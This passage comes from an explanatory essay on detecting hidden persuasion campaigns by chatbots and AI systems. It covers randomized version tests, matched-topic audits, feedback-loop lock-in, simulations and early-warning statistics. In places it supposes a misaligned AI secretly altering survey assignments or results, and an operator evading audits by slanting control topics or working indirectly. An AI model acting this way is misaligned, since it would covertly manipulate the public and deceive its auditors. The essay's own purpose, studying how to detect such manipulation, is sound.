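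Old versions also become less useful, and frustrated users will leave. If those who leave differ politically from those who stay, the two groups stop being comparable. Surveying everyone originally assigned, including those who have left, keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the measured effect. As with cable television, people in the new group may also tell people in the old group what they have read.

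The method depends on trusting the provider, so it is a poor test when the provider is the suspect. A company that wanted to hide a tilt could put the same tilt into both versions, and the gap between the groups would be zero. It could also leave the targeted issue out of the survey or decline to publish. If the suspect is an AI system acting without the company's knowledge, honest managers are not enough protection, because a system that writes the company's code or analyses its surveys might be able to change who is in which group or alter the results.

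An outside body could take over the most important steps by drawing the random list, keeping a sealed copy of the old version and running the survey itself. Volunteers in each group could donate their conversations so that it could check that people were getting the right version. A simpler option is to give every user a setting, as X did by accident. If providers had to let people choose an older version, independent researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one version or the other and pay them to use it. Because they worked independently, Gauthier and colleagues had a smaller sample and mostly had to take participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. They also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

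### Topics on which the source has something to gain

When investigators can't assign people at random, they can compare issues as well as people. A source that pursues its own interests should shift opinion more on topics that affect those interests than on similar topics that don't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* similarly compares basic income, which AI companies have a motive to promote, with abortion, in which they have no evident stake.

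Suppose a company in Country B sells a chatbot and would lose money if the government required AI developers to have a licence. Investigators ask chatbot users and non-users whether they support such licences, and whether they support licences for pesticide makers, which involve similar concerns about safety and red tape but do not affect the company. They repeat the survey two years later.

| Support for licensing | Users | Non-users | Difference between the changes |
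|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 60% → 54% (−6) | 60% → 58% (−2) | −4 |
| Pesticide makers | 70% → 67% (−3) | 70% → 69% (−1) | −2 |
| AI minus pesticide | | | −2 |

The four-point drop in the first row may overstate the chatbot's effect on support for AI licensing, because users also turned against pesticide licensing by two points more than non-users did. Perhaps many of them run small businesses and had come to dislike regulation in general. Subtracting the second row from the first removes that general change and leaves a two-point drop specific to AI licensing.

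Each extra subtraction adds sampling error. If all eight percentages came from separate samples, each sample would need about 39,000 people to give investigators an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point effect. Asking the same people both questions at both dates would require far fewer people. Using more pairs of topics also helps. If the company had no influence and ten pairs moved independently, nine or more would favour its interests only about 1 per cent of the time. In practice, opinions on related topics move together, so ten pairs would provide weaker evidence than that. Investigators should also choose the pairs before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find a matched topic that made the company look guilty or innocent.

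Auditors can apply the same subtraction to a chatbot's answers without a survey. If a new version became less favourable to AI licensing but its answers about pesticides did not change, they would know to investigate the change on licensing. The February 2025 instruction to Grok would have stood out in such a test because it protected the company's owner.

Honest causes can produce the same pattern. People who find a chatbot useful may come to oppose strict rules for AI even if it never argues against them, but using it gives them no reason to change their minds about pesticides. Users of a rival's chatbot would be a better comparison than non-users, since they have had a similar experience. If both companies want weaker regulation, though, both chatbots might push users the same way. The best topics to compare are those on which the companies want opposite things, such as whether governments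 should restrict AI models that anyone can download.

An operator who expected this test could also shift opinion on the matched topics, so that support for pesticide licensing fell by the same amount and the final subtraction came to zero. That would take more effort and give auditors more slanted answers to find. The operator could also work indirectly, by making users trust technical experts more or government inspectors less, and neither subject would be on a list of topics about AI. Investigators can keep their list secret, but they still have to know the source's goal. They can learn a company's interests from its accounts and lobbying, but a misaligned AI system may have a goal that nobody has thought to ask about.

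## Loss of diversity as an early warning of lock-in

An investigation can correctly identify a coordinated campaign but come too late. Suppose officials in Country B delete the planted accounts in month 60, when support for the meat tax has risen from 40 to 50 per cent. Support might drift back towards 40 per cent, or it might stay at 50 because people now hear the arguments from friends, teachers and newspapers with no connection to the accounts. If it stays at 50, opinion has passed the point of lock-in, and exposing the campaign no longer reverses the shift.

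A fall in the diversity of people's views might give warning before that point, which would be valuable even if it did not show who was responsible. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. That definition is narrower than the one used here. Country B could be stuck at 50 per cent with its people as divided as ever, and a measure of diversity would give no warning of that.

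### An AI that learns from the people it teaches

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of one AI and a group of people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as how far a meat tax would cut meat consumption. At every step, each of them makes a new, imperfect measurement. The people also tell the AI what they currently believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and broadcasts the result.

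Each side mistakes the other's view for independent evidence. Suppose Ana thinks the tax would cut meat consumption by 8 per cent. The AI learns this from Ana and later gives an answer close to 8. Ana takes the answer as confirmation and reports the same belief with more confidence, and the AI learns from that too, although neither has any new evidence about meat consumption.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how many people there are and how much trust flows in each direction:

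(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

N counts the AI and all the people, λ₁ (lambda) is the weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself, and 0.1 means a tenth as much. The left side is what one unit of confidence becomes after a trip around the loop, from the AI to everyone and back. With N = 101 there are 100 people:

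| Trust in each direction | One unit after one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | 1,024 |

New measurements add evidence at a steady rate. Below the threshold, this evidence eventually outweighs the echo, and everyone converges on the truth. Above it, the echo of the earliest beliefs grows exponentially and outweighs whatever people learn later. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, groups found the truth when the left side was set to 0.9, but all 15 groups became certain of a wrong number when it was set to 1.1.

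The theorem does not give the size of the error, however, and it may be small. If 100 people's first measurements are typically off by ten points in random directions, their average is off by about one point, and the group would lock in an error of roughly that size. A shared bias at the start would be more serious, because averaging does not remove it. The model does not include a campaign, but an early push from a hidden operator would persist in the same way as an early chance error.

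### What the threshold assumes

The formula requires a trust level of only 0.1, and far less with millions of users, but people give less weight to each member of a larger group. Qiu and colleagues concede this in a footnote, noting that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI spread a total weight of 1 evenly over its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1). The number of people would then cancel out, and lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, meaning people trusted the AI more than their own evidence.

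The double counting matters just as much. Users who knew that a chatbot had learned from people like them could discount its agreement, which would weaken the loop. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human data, counteract it. They leave open which effect is stronger.

In this model, lock-in also ends if trust collapses. If trust fell from 0.2 to 0.05 after ten trips around the loop, ten more trips would shrink the old echo to its original size, and new evidence would outweigh it. Under these equations, a scandal that made people distrust the AI could lead them to abandon a belief that years of contrary evidence had not changed.

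### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They reasoned that if new versions of a model learn from users and reinforce what users already think, users' messages should become less diverse after each new version is released.

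A language model picked out the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and clustering software arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. "Vegetarianism" and "animal welfare" might share a small branch, while "vegetarianism" and "baptism" share only a very large one. The main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and uses the size of the smallest branch containing both. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. If everything people wrote about fell within a branch holding one thousandth of a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5. The main analysis kept only the 2.5 per cent of concepts that concerned morality, politics or religion.

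Diversity can change for many reasons over a year, so the researchers used a regression kink design. This method fits one curve to the data before a known date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Suppose diversity had been falling by one point a month and began to fall by three on the day the new version came out. Gradual influences, such as a changing mix of users, should change the slope slowly, so a sharp kink on that day suggests that the new version contributed to the faster decline.

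| Moral, political and religious concepts | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, trend over the whole period | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trend over the whole period | Rose |
| GPT-4, at the switch to version 0125 | Turned downwards |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, at the switch to version 0613 | Turned downwards |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, at the switch to version 0125 | Turned downwards |

All five results are statistically significant, but not all of them hold when diversity is measured in other ways. For the last switch, four of the six measures the researchers tried showed no significant change, and one of those four moved towards more diversity. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the pattern was not just due to a change in who the users were. Among these users, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two fell significantly.

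Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates, which is a standard weakness of kink designs that use time. Four months of GPT-4 data are missing. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, although the researchers doubt this explains the gap in moral and political subjects. A kink also cannot separate a feedback loop from any other effect of a new version. For example, if the new model wrote better code or refused more requests, people would have asked it for different things.

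A deeper problem for detecting campaigns is that the measure tracks which subjects people discuss, not which side they take. Someone who opposes a meat tax and someone who supports it may both write about farmers, prices and climate. If the second person persuaded the first, the concepts in their messages could stay the same. Tracking shared words such as "delve" has the same limitation.

Diversity could be a misleading warning sign even if opinion were measured perfectly. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share in favour. In Country B, the variance rises from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The campaign makes the country more divided right up to month 60, and diversity would begin to fall only once support passed half.

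### The same population with and without a campaign

Simulations let researchers remove a campaign partway through and see how much of its effect remains. In a 50-step discussion of abortion on their simulated forum, He and colleagues withdrew the campaign's 80 AI agents at different steps. When the agents left at step 10, opposition to abortion ended about one point higher than in a forum that never had them. Withdrawal at step 20 left part of the shift in place, and withdrawal at step 30 left about 5.5 points.

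That is what lock-in would look like, though the size of the lasting shift is uncertain. He and colleagues describe withdrawing the agents at the latest point as equivalent to leaving them in place throughout, yet agents who stayed raised opposition by 12.5 points in the main experiment on abortion. The steps also have no fixed length in real time, so nobody can convert step 30 into a number of months.

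Diversity loss is a poor sign of a campaign because simulated populations lose diversity without one. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had groups of 30 language-model characters discuss eight claims, with and without campaigns. The paired groups had the same personalities, starting attitudes and network. Without a campaign, the variance of opinions fell by 29 to 45 per cent on every claim, so an alarm triggered by a 25 per cent fall would have given a false positive on all eight.

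Average opinion in the undisturbed groups also drifted. On a scale from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance), it fell by 0.15 on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths. When two campaigns competed over the autism claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total movement. Without the undisturbed groups for comparison, an analyst would have attributed all of the movement to the campaigns.

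Campaigns made the groups still more uniform, and most of the shifts in opinion outlasted eight rounds without messages. But campaigns claiming that genetically modified food and 5G networks harm health shifted opinion only a little, and it shifted back once they stopped.

*IO Factory* also uses paired runs, and calls the extra movement in the direction the operators wanted "directional lift". If average trust in a government fell from 5.0 to 4.5 when operators tried to lower it, and from 5.0 to 4.8 without them, the lift would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Over 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 simulated citizens each, the lift on a ten-point scale was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions.

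In these runs the campaigns made opinion more varied. The spread of opinion ended 5 per cent wider in the runs about Russia and insects, and 22 per cent wider in those about public institutions, than it did without operators. Only about half the citizens had any recorded contact with an operator's account, so the campaigns may have pulled those people away from the rest. A campaign can narrow the range of opinion in one simulation and widen it in another.

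### Why simulated people are weak evidence

The choice of language model can decide the outcome before any discussion begins. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten characters a mixture of views on subsidies for electric cars and questioned them over 20 rounds. They repeated this with different models playing the characters. In some runs the characters discussed the subject, and in others they only answered the questionnaire repeatedly. The figures are standard deviations on a scale from −1 to +1.

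| Model playing all ten characters | Spread at the start | After 20 rounds of discussion | After 20 rounds without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With Claude Opus 5, the characters converged just as much in the silent runs, which had no conversation, as they did when they talked. The same questionnaire made them diverge with GPT-4.1. A researcher who had used only Claude Opus 5 and skipped the silent runs might have concluded that conversation destroys diversity.

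Models also have built-in leanings that can override their instructions. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, the model told to argue that the vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97 per cent of its messages. They cite a comparison with real group discussions in which models playing people converged more than real people did, and they present their findings as facts about artificial populations. *IO Factory* has a further limitation. Its designers chose the rule that determines how far each message moves a citizen, so its lift measures the effects of that rule. Simulations can show that a warning sign can fail, because that takes only one counterexample, but they cannot establish how long a real public takes to reach lock-in.

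### Slow recovery from small shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists use a different warning called critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. This warning does not depend on people becoming alike. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge, but as the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a small nudge sends it over the edge. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* explains the slowing as a weakening of the feedbacks that maintain the status quo, and proposes looking for it in changes people want as well as in ones they fear.

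Applied to opinion, the idea concerns how the average moves over time:

next month's distance from normal = r × this month's distance + new shocks

The number r is the share of a shock that remains after a month. Suppose a food scare lifts support for the meat tax by four points. If r is 0.5, two points remain after one month and one point after two months. If r is 0.9, more than three points remain after two months. As r rises, successive readings resemble each other more (statisticians call this autocorrelation), and support fluctuates more because the effects of shocks accumulate.

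| r | Months for a shock to halve | Size of typical fluctuations, compared with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 times |
| 0.97 | 23 | 3.6 times |

Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, looked for this pattern in American politics. In their model, some people never change sides, and the others either copy the majority of their peers or judge each side on its appeal. When copying is common enough, opinion shows hysteresis, meaning that restoring the original conditions does not restore the original opinion. California seemed to fit the model. It voted Republican for president from 1980 to 1988, switched to the Democrats in 1992, and still voted Democratic in 2000, although Republican candidates had by then regained their appeal in reliably Republican states. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in 17 other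 states.

They then examined presidential approval ratings in four periods and found slowing only in 1991, a year before the shift. This is a direct test on opinion data, but it covers only one transition, which they identified after the fact. President George H. W. Bush's approval was also falling from its peak after the Gulf War, and a long decline raises autocorrelation by itself unless the analyst removes the trend first. Migration and generational turnover were changing California's electorate, so the shift could have happened without any lock-in among its voters. The model also forecast poorly. In 2016 Chung and colleagues calculated that the Republican candidate would lose with between 175 and 228 electoral votes if President Obama's approval stayed near 52 per cent. Approval did stay near that level, but Donald Trump won with 304 electoral votes.

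*Critical Dynamics In Population Vaccinating Behavior* covers an event with a clearer date, the measles outbreak at Disneyland in 2014–15. It reports slowing in tweets about the measles vaccine and in Google searches about measles, in California and across the United States. The signal began to grow several years before the outbreak, as vaccination rates declined. But the outbreak alarmed people, and the population moved away from the tipping point. The warning was arguably correct even though the population never tipped. The signal also didn't indicate why confidence in the vaccine had weakened.

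Simulated data give reason for caution about using social media this way. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) modelled an epidemic together with the posts people write about it. Rising variance and autocorrelation were most reliable as warning signals in the reported cases and only weakly predictive in the posts. Olajide and colleagues also note that such signals work best with long records and frequent observations, and that a system can cross its threshold well before any visible change.

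Opinion poll series are too short and infrequent to detect a rise in r reliably. An analyst would need about 46 perfect monthly readings from before the rise and 46 from after it, nearly eight years in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would take about 20 years of readings on each side. Perfect daily readings would cut that only to about 12 years on each side, because the analyst still has to wait for enough shocks to come and go. On issues where natural changes never fade, r is already 1 and cannot rise. A campaign could also move opinion steadily without changing how opinion recovers from shocks, in which case r would not rise.

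### The race between detection and persistence

Exposing a campaign undoes it only if

time to raise the alarm + time to find the cause + time to respond < time to lock-in

Country B's campaign takes 60 months to add ten points. These waits are for the first term on the left and use the earlier assumptions.

| Signal | Time needed in Country B | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated audit of a chatbot | About a day | Investigators suspect that chatbot and have saved its old answers |
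| Coordination detector | Two weeks | The accounts are loud, not quiet |
| Gap between 10,000 exposed and 10,000 unexposed people | 12 months | Investigators know who was exposed, and natural events affect both groups equally |
| Monthly CUSUM | 35 months on average | Opinion wanders by half a point a month |
| Three panel interviews | Four years | The campaign converts adults, and for good |
| Critical slowing down | Nearly eight years | r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
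| Loss of diversity | Unknown | The campaign narrows opinion instead of widening it |

Suppose the CUSUM alarm goes off in month 35 and investigators need another year to find and delete the accounts. By month 47 the campaign has added nearly eight points. If lock-in takes 48 months, investigators have deleted the accounts a month before it happens, but if it takes 24, they are almost two years late. No study has measured which figure is closer for a real public, or whether there is a single point of no return, since people might settle into a new opinion one at a time.

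A slower campaign is harder to detect before it reaches its goal, provided that its gains last. Halving the speed doubles the time needed to add ten points, but it quadruples the time needed to distinguish the trend from natural opinion change. At 0.1 points a month, the campaign reaches ten points after 100 months, and the fixed test detects it after 196 months.

The advantage reverses if the shift in opinion fades quickly. In the chatbot experiment, a shift in views about social media shrank by about two thirds in eight weeks, or 45 per cent a month. At that rate, an operator would have to add 4.5 points every month to hold a ten-point gain, which is 27 times Country B's pace, and polls would show the initial surge almost at once. If gains faded by only 1 per cent a month, adding 0.1 points a month would be enough. How long a small change of mind lasts therefore matters more to this race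 than any improvement in the detectors, and it is the quantity researchers know least about.

Sometimes a vote sets the deadline, regardless of how long the shift in opinion would last. If Country B votes on the meat tax in month 58, investigators have to finish before then, even if opinion would have drifted back by month 70.

Researchers could directly measure how long a shift in opinion lasts. They could show consenting volunteers one-sided material for one, six or twelve months, then stop and question everyone again a year later. If the shift faded at the same rate in all three groups, a slow campaign would have to keep running to keep its gains. If it faded more slowly after twelve months of exposure than after one, investigators would have a first estimate of how long they have to detect a campaign before its effects become more lasting.
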